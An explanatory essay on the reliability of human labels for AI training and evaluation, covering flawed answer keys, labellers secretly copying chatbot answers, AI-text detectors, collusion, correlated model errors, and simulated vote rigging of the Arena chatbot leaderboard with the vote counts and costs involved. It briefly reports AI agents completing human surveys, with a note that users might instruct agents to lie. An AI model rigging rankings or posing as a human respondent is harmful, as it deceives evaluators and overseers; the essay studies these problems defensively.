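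Each time a solver's answer matches the key, it is evidence that the key is right. Suppose 20% of keys are wrong, and an expert solver matches a correct key 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After one match, the chance that the key is wrong falls from 20% to 3%. After two matches it is about 0.4%, provided the solvers' errors are independent. If the writer and both solvers share a misconception, the matches are much weaker evidence.

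Across all the questions GPQA collected, experts gave the intended answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, the expert described a mistake of their own, and counting these as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore have been faulty, which is close to what FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam. It seems that experts who write very hard questions get many of them wrong under either scheme, and that the schemes differ mainly in whether the errors are found. GPQA's "diamond" set, which developers mostly use, keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. The post's author still expects a few errors in it. One physics question kept its faulty wording even though the second expert had pointed out the problem, because the project revised questions only once, after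 the first expert's answer.

GPQA's better checking did not require vastly more money. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding the author's salary, or roughly $270 for each of the 448 questions in its main version. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per public question. All the prize money went to question writers, whereas in the post's rough breakdown of GPQA's costs, writing took only a quarter of the paid time and solving took the rest.

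Writers' pay can also depend on checks of their questions. *QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading comprehension, gave its 22 writers detailed feedback from people who tried the questions. It also paid bonuses for questions that met its standard for difficulty, aiming to reward those that were hard but answerable and unambiguous. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) describes a riskier arrangement, in which writers earned $2 a question and another $1 if it fooled an AI model. Five people then answered each question, which gave the researchers a chance to catch questions that fooled the model only because they were faulty.

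### Whether higher pay buys accuracy

Higher pay can improve labels by making the job worth keeping, which raises B, or by attracting people who know more. Some evidence supports the second route. Jin and colleagues report that SuperGPQA, a much larger test, first took submissions from a broad crowd and rejected 63% of them, then switched to experts only. But experts differ from a general crowd in much more than their pay.

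Bonuses for correct answers seem to increase effort. GPQA's non-experts spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, which the post attributes partly to the bonuses and partly to their own interest. But a person without the relevant training may work for 35 minutes and still be wrong.

The structure of a bonus can also affect how hard people try. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) compared an AI system with people who earned $3 to $6 for each question they answered. For each correct answer, they also received a bonus equal to that fee if they scored at least 80%, half the fee if they scored between 60% and 80%, and $1 if they scored lower. On a 20-question quiz at $5 a question, getting 16 right instead of 15 would add $42.50 to a person's earnings. Someone who expected to get fewer than 12 right would earn only $1 more for each extra correct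 answer and might reasonably stop trying.

None of these projects varied the pay while keeping the people and the task the same, so we can't separate the effect of money from that of expertise or interest. The large prizes for Humanity's Last Exam attracted thousands of difficult questions along with many wrong answers, which suggests that what a payment rewards matters more than its size. A buyer can pay for correctness only when someone can verify the answer, and buyers of preference comparisons can usually check a label only against other people's opinions. A higher bonus also won't produce a true judgement from a labeller who has no opinion.

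## Labellers who quietly use AI

A labeller who has no opinion can get one from a chatbot in seconds. Chatbots also make shirking less risky, because a pasted answer is fluent and on topic, so a buyer who would reject gibberish may well accept it. But labellers use AI in several ways, some of which do little harm.

### Four practices

A labeller who pastes in a model's answer corrupts any kind of label, from a written critique to a choice between two responses, even when the answer is correct. A good model will often answer a question with a checkable answer more accurately than a tired person, so a developer who only wanted right answers to train on could get better data this way.

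A labeller may read the item, ask a model and then agree with its answer. This can improve factual labels, for example when the model points out an arithmetic error that the labeller then checks. It does more harm to labels on matters of taste, such as which of two responses is warmer, because the labeller has nothing to check the model's answer against. A labeller who is persuaded by a good argument has still made a considered judgement, so the label is honest, but its errors will tend to match the model's. A labeller who accepts the model's answer without thinking gives a corrupted label, which looks identical to the honest one in the data.

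Using AI to polish one's own text doesn't change scores, categories or choices, and it can make a clumsy critique easier to follow. But it spoils labels collected for their wording, such as sample answers people write for a chatbot to imitate. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that among survey participants who used AI, the most common reason was wanting help expressing their thoughts. Janet Xu, one of the researchers who ran that survey, worries less about this than about people who use a model's account of what others think.

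Machine translation lets labellers judge material, or explain a judgement, in a language they know less well. It usually preserves facts but may change tone, so a labeller who rates the politeness of a machine-translated answer is partly rating the translation.

Researchers disagree about when crowd workers may use AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked when it is acceptable in tasks that collect written answers. Of 120 people who replied, 22 mentioned polishing, six mentioned help for non-native speakers, and 14 said it was never acceptable.

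### How common it is

The estimate people still quote most comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise a medical abstract, and collected 46 summaries. They also had 128 summaries certainly written by people, because Ribeiro and West had used the same task in a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT and trained a classifier to distinguish these from the human ones. It was 99% accurate in tests.

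The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The well-known range of 33–46% therefore reflects two choices of threshold. The small number of summaries creates more uncertainty than the choice of threshold does, and the two 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly marked 30% of human-written summaries as AI-written would still get all five right 17% of the time. More convincingly, of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, the classifier marked ten as AI-written.

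A follow-up on Prolific that July, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the share at about a third of 168 workers. One of its estimates corrects for the classifier's mistakes, and the usual formula for this is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a classifier flags 33% of texts, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, the share of AI text after correcting for these errors is (0.33 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 35%. The correction is small here, but if the true share were 1%, the same classifier would flag about 3% of texts, and most of those would be human-written.

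Both studies date from ChatGPT's first year and used a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) later found that 34% of participants admitted to having used AI for written survey answers, including those who did so only rarely.

The most recent direct measurement, in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), comes from a five-minute survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted using AI. Although participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98%, they flagged four of 50 (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some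 of them may not have been separate people.

AI use on Prolific was measured at a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025, but these figures don't establish that it fell, because the 2023 task was a summary, the 2025 task asked for opinions, and the detection methods differed. Xu and Malkin also deliberately counted people who used AI to polish their answers along with those who pasted in its output, so 8% is not a corruption rate. Still, the gap between the two platforms is much too large for these problems to explain, and where a developer recruits probably matters more than anything else in the study.

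Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 reported noticing AI use. Among those with more than five years of experience, the share was 60%. These are shares of researchers, not of answers, and people who had encountered the problem were probably more likely to take part. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in some of it.

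Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate of AI use for preference comparisons or expert labelling, the kinds of labelling that matter most for AI oversight. The best evidence comes from journalism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, Cox obtained internal documents about contractors who work on OpenAI's models and interviewed three of them. All three said reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One described AI use as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

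Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said, adding that the job gave them no joy or sense of contributing to society. This sounds more like boredom than fraud, though a dismissed worker has reason to describe it that way.

One of the documents bars contractors who review other people's work from using AI to review or write feedback, including Grammarly and AI translation. It also bars GPTZero and all other AI-detection tools because "They are not reliable." Reviewers are supposed to look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell the suspected person what raised the suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

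Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, the data vendor. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert confirmed to have used AI. It did not explain how it confirms this. A contractor said that colleagues often post examples in Slack channels to ask whether they were AI-generated, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post only examples that already look suspicious, and the contractors who answer can't know either.

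This evidence doesn't show how common undisclosed AI use is, because the number of dismissals includes only the people reviewers caught and would rise if either AI use or enforcement increased. The case does show that some labellers use AI without disclosing it in work that vendors sell as expert human judgement, and that at least one client's project relies on human readers to detect it.

### How reliable AI-text detectors are

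The ban on detectors would have been easy to defend in 2023, when Veselovsky and his co-authors gave GPTZero ten ChatGPT summaries and it detected six. Detectors are much better now. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on more than 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts.

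Those documents averaged 751 words, but a labeller's critique may be two sentences long. Desai and colleagues also left non-English text out of their false-alarm figures. On news articles newer than the models, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written, and some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is a problem when a vendor checks everything. If the errors are independent, an honest contractor who writes 200 critiques has a 63% chance of being falsely accused at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 2%. The advice to judge the overall pattern is therefore sound whether a person or a program does the judging.

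Partial AI use is harder to detect. Desai and colleagues separate who wrote the prose from who had the ideas, which is close to the difference between a labeller using AI to polish their writing and borrowing its opinion. When people had the ideas and AI wrote or edited the text, the leading models detected the AI prose about 80% of the time. When people retold a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI ideas in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The texts were stories, which contain far more ideas than a typical critique.

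Stricter detection of polishing also means more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram rarely labelled these essays "AI", but its false-alarm rate was much higher when its "mixed" label also counted as AI use. Detectors can also miss AI text that has been deliberately disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) put AI text through an automatic rewriting tool. Pangram's average score then dropped to between 0.03 and 0.04 for texts from recent years, and the correlation between its scores and GPTZero's fell from 0.74 to 0.19.

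The signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for have weaknesses. The evidence on speed is mixed. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the 2025 version of the Prolific study, people who admitted using AI finished 22% faster. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than everyone else, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference could be chance. Reading answers by eye worked fairly well. When two raters judged the answers to Xu and Malkin's survey, 80% of the people they suspected had also set off the copy-paste or self-report checks. Xu and Malkin attribute this to users not trying to hide their AI use.

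Detectors are now reliable for long, unedited English text but probably still unreliable for short critiques. The sensible use of a detector is to decide whose work deserves a closer look. When a labeller only chooses between two responses, there is no prose to test, so a developer has to look for patterns across many labels.

### What a borrowed label cannot reveal

Human labels are useful for oversight because people can notice faults that a model misses. If a model approves a subtly wrong medical answer, and the labeller asks the same model and agrees with it, the developer won't see the disagreement that would have alerted them. Using another company's model helps only partly, because leading models make many of the same errors.

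Copying can also make an AI judge look much better than it is. If the judge agrees with honest labellers on 71% of comparisons, and labellers copy 30% of the labels from it, measured agreement rises to 80% (0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3).

In training data, a modest amount of copying can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, but a popular chatbot always picks B:

| Share of labellers who stop judging | Votes for A if they copy the chatbot | Votes for A if they click at random |
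|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One in six | 50% | 58% |
| One in three | 40% | 57% |

Random clicking weakens the measured preference for response A over B but leaves A ahead, so collecting more labels eventually recovers it. If a third of labellers copy the chatbot, more labels only make the reward model more confident that B is better. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), AI-made labels are biased wherever the model's probability of preferring a response differs from people's. Where the two probabilities match, copying doesn't change the average label.

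Responses written with AI also tend to be less varied. In the Prolific study, the summaries that looked AI-written scored 46% on a measure of similarity to one another, against 27% for the rest. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, and 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did. When asked how drone operators should treat personal data, the answers flagged as AI-written covered more themes but mentioned deleting the data much less often (11% against 30%).

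AI answers also tend to be milder. Zulkey reports that Xu and her co-authors found human survey answers from before ChatGPT to be more concrete and emotional, with more dehumanising language about some groups, while AI answers were more neutral. A developer who relied on AI answers to learn how a response might offend people would miss the strong reactions the labels are supposed to capture.

### When the AI is more accurate

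One serious argument holds that labellers' quiet use of AI doesn't matter much, because the AI may be the better labeller. An early study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, described in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Replace the Underpaid Workers Who Train AI, Researchers Say*, found that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between models and people closely tracked agreement among people. The study's 165 US crowd workers agreed less with the same people, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI out. The AI-written summaries on Prolific kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones.

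On factual tasks the argument is often right about accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a crowd worker 80%. A worker who copies the model improves the labels, and a developer could use them to train a weaker model. But if the labels are meant to test that same model, it will score 100%, and its errors will be invisible. Honest labels match the model on 77% of questions (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). If the developer knows that workers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's, the model's true accuracy follows:

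(0.77 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.95

So replacing the worse labels with the better ones turns a right answer into a useless one. Gilardi's study also depended on human labels made without AI. As Vice notes, it measured ChatGPT's accuracy against trained human annotators, and the comparison would have been worthless if those annotators had been using ChatGPT.

Labellers who use AI also probably don't pass on its full accuracy. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, against 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people pasted in AI answers to the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

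Accuracy is hard to define on preference tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is typically no true label, because people may legitimately prefer different things. High agreement with people can therefore be misleading. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two people chosen at random agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A model that always picks A agrees with a random person 73% of the time, so it looks like a better labeller than a human. But a dataset made from its choices would contain no votes for B. With the human votes, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is about 1. With the model's votes, that gap would have no upper limit, and the reward model would learn that everyone prefers A.

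A model can reasonably replace a human labeller when the answer can be checked and the developer won't use the label to evaluate that model or a closely related one. The developer needs to know that this has happened, and if it knows, it can run the model itself for much less than it would pay a labeller.

### How visible suggestions shift judgement

Secret consultation is hard to study, but several developers and researchers openly show labellers an AI's suggestions and ask them to review them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this practice in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people judged each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's tags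 without being told the source, some saw the same tags with a note that they came from AI, and some saw the tags already highlighted.

The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they were shown GPT-4's tags, depending on how the tags appeared. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five people endorsed rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not prevent the shift.

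Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its tags that are correct with the share of correct tags it finds, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though the model had not improved. The assisted labels also gave a different picture of New Yorkers. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared four times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

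Some of this shift may have been real improvement. With 20 themes to consider, a person can easily overlook one and recognise it once it is suggested. The experiment can't distinguish such corrections from deference to the model, because it had no independent correct answers to compare the labels with. Suggestions also draw attention only to themes the model identified, so they would give people little help in finding ones it missed.

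When the workers had GPT-4's suggested tags, they failed simple checks of understanding no more often, felt more confident, and spent longer on each excerpt (66 to 79 seconds, against 54 without the tags), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. A reviewer who looks for haste or carelessness would therefore probably miss this kind of influence. GPT-4 is an old model, and experts might resist its suggestions more than crowd workers did. But a newer model's suggestions are more often right, which gives people better reason to accept them without checking.

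### Discouraging AI use

The Prolific follow-up also tested two remedies on 720 workers. It asked some of them, directly or indirectly, not to use AI, and it put obstacles in the way of others by showing the text as an image or blocking copy and paste. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

| | No obstacle | Text as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
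| Indirect request ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with an obstacle to using it, cut AI use by almost half. The direct request alone seems to have reduced admissions of AI use more than AI use itself. Self-reported use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell by less than four percentage points. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. The direct request also reduced the share of essential keywords in the summaries, by 5.8% in the 2025 version of the study. The researchers think workers may have become reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

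Making AI harder to use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes evidence that makes AI use easy to spot, so they recommend allowing copying and pasting and recording it. On Prolific, where they only asked people to promise not to use AI, suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, though this could be due to chance.

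Requests for human answers may have more effect on AI agents that fill in forms by themselves. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three commercial agents on their survey. Google's refused every time. Anthropic's often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's completed the version with the request in seven of 30 attempts. When Anthropic's and Perplexity's agents finished, they almost always disclosed that they were AI. Developers shouldn't count on this honesty lasting, because these products change quickly and users may find ways to instruct them to lie.

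Better instructions remove one motive for using AI. Xu told Zulkey that many participants turn to it when they find a task unclear. Rules about AI use are often unclear too, and a labeller who thinks of Grammarly as a spellchecker may break a ban without realising it. The guideline for human labellers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from preference data, openly addressed the use of language models and web search. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that where a project permits some AI use, workers should receive examples of what is allowed and disclose which tool they used and for what.

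A total ban on AI use is simpler to enforce, and it makes sense for labels that will be used to check an AI. But it gives someone who only fixed their grammar the same reason to hide it as someone who pasted the whole answer. If developers let labellers polish their writing with AI and disclose it, they could keep the honest judgements of people who write awkwardly, though some labellers would surely describe pasting as polishing.

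## Collusion and other ways labels stop being independent

Two labellers who paste in the same chatbot's answer will agree even if they have never met. Developers usually treat agreement as evidence that a label is right, because people who judge an item separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. That reasoning fails when the labels come from a shared source instead of separate judgments of the item.

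In collusion, labellers deliberately coordinate their answers, so their agreement is no longer evidence of the truth. A colluder's label is corrupted because it records the group's answer. The exception is the person whose answer the others adopt, who may have judged the item carefully.

### Four routes to the same answer

The simplest form of collusion is an answer-sharing group. For example, five labellers each read a fifth of the items, then all submit the same answers and get paid for the full set. They don't need to intend any harm to the buyer. In 2014, KhudaBukhsh and co-authors published a paper on detecting "non-adversarial collusion" in crowdsourcing, which *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites. Group members can also warn one another about items they recognise as tests.

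One person with several accounts, like the man who said Outlier had blocked 40 of his, can submit labels that aren't independent without colluding with anyone. If he read an item carefully and gave his honest answer from three accounts, each label would record a considered judgement, so the corruption rate ε would be zero, but the buyer would have paid for three opinions and received one. Assigning work at random helps a lot. If 40 of 1,000 accounts belong to one person and the platform picks five at random for each item, he gets two or more votes on fewer than 1.5% of items. If labellers choose their own items, he can vote on the same item from as many of his accounts as he likes.

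Sharing tips is usually innocent. Suppose a labeller posts on a forum that the client wants any mention of a drug dose marked as unsafe. People who read the post still look at each item and decide for themselves, so their labels are honest. A correct tip works like a clearer instruction, but a wrong one leads everyone who read it to make the same mistake.

Labels also stop being independent when annotators copy from the same AI model, even if they never contact each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, call such answers "cheap signals" because they take little effort to get and can agree more closely than careful judgements do. This is probably the hardest case to police, since there is no group to infiltrate or shared address to trace.

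Labellers' intent affects which answers they give. Those who collude to save effort want to pass review, so they have reason to agree on something plausible and often correct, whereas a saboteur wants the group to be wrong. Once the answers are fixed, intent makes no difference to the damage, because a majority vote depends only on the labels. Intent should also affect how the buyer responds. When labellers have followed a bad tip about the task in good faith, the remedy is an official clarification, and banning them would remove some of the most conscientious labellers.

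### What correlated labels are worth

The formula introduced earlier for the effective number of independent votes comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each of n labellers' errors has variance σ², and the correlation between any two labellers' errors averages ρ. The average of their errors then has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent labellers, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

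m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five labellers with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 1.8. However many labellers the buyer adds, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The damage to a majority vote depends on what the correlated labellers answer. In the table, two labellers join three honest, independent ones, who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. In the last row, the three honest labellers have stopped judging too.

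| The panel of five | Majority correct | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two more honest, independent labellers | 94% | 33% |
| Two who agree on the wrong answer | 51% | 1% |
| Two who copy one AI that is right 80% of the time | 90% | 41% |
| All five copy that AI | 80% | 100% |

When the two extra labellers agree on the wrong answer, all three honest labellers must be right to outvote them, which happens 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the time. If the two copy an AI instead and the AI is right, the majority is right as long as at least one honest labeller is, which happens 99.2% of the time. If the AI is wrong, all three honest labellers must again be right. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the majority is right 0.8 × 0.992 + 0.2 × 0.512, or 89.6%, of the time.

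The three honest labellers would achieve exactly the same result by themselves, whatever level of accuracy they share with the AI. The buyer therefore gains nothing from paying for the two extra labels.

A buyer who judged quality by agreement would rank the last row as the best data in the table. When five independent labellers all agree, their label is right 99.9% of the time, but when five people all copy the AI, their label is right only 80% of the time.

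The formula and the table don't always match. In the third row, only one of the ten pairs of labellers is correlated, so ρ averages 0.1 and the formula gives 3.6 effective labellers, but the vote is only as accurate as a vote of three. Two people who are wrong on every item do even more harm, but their errors never vary, so there is no correlation to measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) likewise warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority is right.

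*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) calls collusion impossible to detect without true answers. This is correct if the whole panel colludes, because five people copying one answer and five flawless experts produce the same pattern of agreement. But if some labellers are honest, colluders can stand out by agreeing unusually often. Two independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, so the chance that they agree on 20 in a row is about one in 2,200. However, 1,000 such labellers form almost 500,000 pairs, so if they all labelled the same 20 items, more than 200 honest pairs would match perfectly by luck.

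Direct evidence of collusion in real labelling work is hard to find because colluders have no reason to identify themselves, so researchers often simulate collusion. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method that can identify large numbers of adversaries, including ones who cooperate, from how labellers' answers vary together. Small groups are probably harder to find, though three colluders are enough to control a panel of five. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) simulated collusion among academic reviewers. One algorithm was near-perfect at detecting groups that marked rivals down once the groups had about 20 members. Another detected even blatant collusion only in groups of at least 80, and missed subtler kinds at every size tested.

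### Different AI models, similar mistakes

Labellers who copy from AI may not produce independent labels even if they all use different models, because models' mistakes are closely related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of results, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated a link between them.

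Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. The second pattern is more worrying because labellers presumably prefer the best chatbots.

Hossain and colleagues found something similar for preference comparisons. Ten AI judges built from smaller open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On average, the errors of leading judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07, so a labeller who copied from a weak model would make more errors, though more independent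 ones.

We can use the correlation to add a case to the table, in which the two extra labellers copy two different AIs, each right 80% of the time, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, compared with 90% if they copy the same AI and 94% if they judge for themselves. Using different AIs recovers less than half of the accuracy lost through copying.

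In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People, presumably in a panel of the same size, were worth 5.8 independent votes, so their errors were also somewhat correlated, but much less so.

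The same gap appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The models were older, including GPT-4o, but the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

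Specialised questions can increase the overlap further. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

Individual pairs of models can differ widely from the average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer GPQA's diamond set five times each. When two models' answers were paired and at least one was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair of models. A developer therefore can't assume one value of ρ for all copied labels, and usually doesn't know which models the labellers used.

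Correlated labels also make weak results look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons, each with votes from the ten open-model judges. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between the two sets of responses in 79% of samples, while one that treated each comparison as a single observation found it in 52%. In more than a quarter of samples, the difference appeared significant only because the test counted overlapping votes as separate evidence.

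### Vote manipulation on public leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards are good for studying coordinated labels because some operators publish past votes, and researchers can add fake ones in a simulation. On the best-known leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a motive to cheat.

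In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated this manipulation with about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed the manipulator could recognise the promoted model's answers 95% of the time, which their tests suggested was realistic. It took 696 votes to move a model from second place to first, and 3,127 to move one from fifth to first. Moving one from 129th to 125th took only 381, because low-ranked models had fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

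Because the promoted model appears in only a small share of contests, the manipulator would have to go through about 206,000 contests to cast the 3,127 votes.

A model's rank on Chatbot Arena also depends on votes between other models, because all the scores are fitted together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 extra votes, or about 1.2% of the total, raised models by roughly ten places if the manipulator used every contest, and by about four if the manipulator used only contests with the promoted model. This idealised test assumed that the manipulator always knew which models were answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the stronger of their two strategies gained about five places on average.

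*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulating under 2% of a set of about 100,000 Arena votes was enough to move many models up two or three places. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same gain on Arena's text leaderboard, which has over five million votes, might take up to 100,000.

That estimate is much higher than the 696 votes in the earlier simulation, mainly because the difficulty depends on how close the competitors are. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of near-equals were the easiest to move. Near-ties also make rankings fragile when nobody is cheating. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough to change which model comes first, which would be about 50 votes out of 1.7 million.

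Even sincere votes can distort a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by up to 15 places by adding votes, up to about 10% of the total, only on the kinds of prompt that suited those models. The added votes were copies of real users' choices, so the distortion came entirely from the mix of prompts.

Both 2025 studies tested defences. Huang and colleagues estimated that manipulating a site with no defences would cost about $440. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each action would cost about $2.20, or roughly $6,900 for 3,127 votes. The total would be far higher if every contest without a vote also needed a new prompt. Checking whether a user's votes fit the usual pattern caught crude manipulators but missed those who otherwise voted like everyone else. Adding random noise to the published scores made these manipulators easier to catch but made the leaderboard less accurate.

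Min and colleagues also got mixed results. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. Discarding votes that contradicted a clear historical favourite reduced a gain of about ten places to six or seven. They point out that a manipulator can weaken any check on individual users by spreading the votes across several accounts.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. It worked with Huang and colleagues, and was adding logins and a stronger bot test when they published. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings, but some could have gone undetected.

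Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the company's later changes to voting. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It described these votes as arbitrary, so the filter may have targeted spam more than manipulation. In January 2026 it applied its vote filters more consistently and began removing duplicate votes on images and videos, which changed the rankings very little. In March 2026 it restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, members of a Discord community could vote on videos made from other people's prompts.

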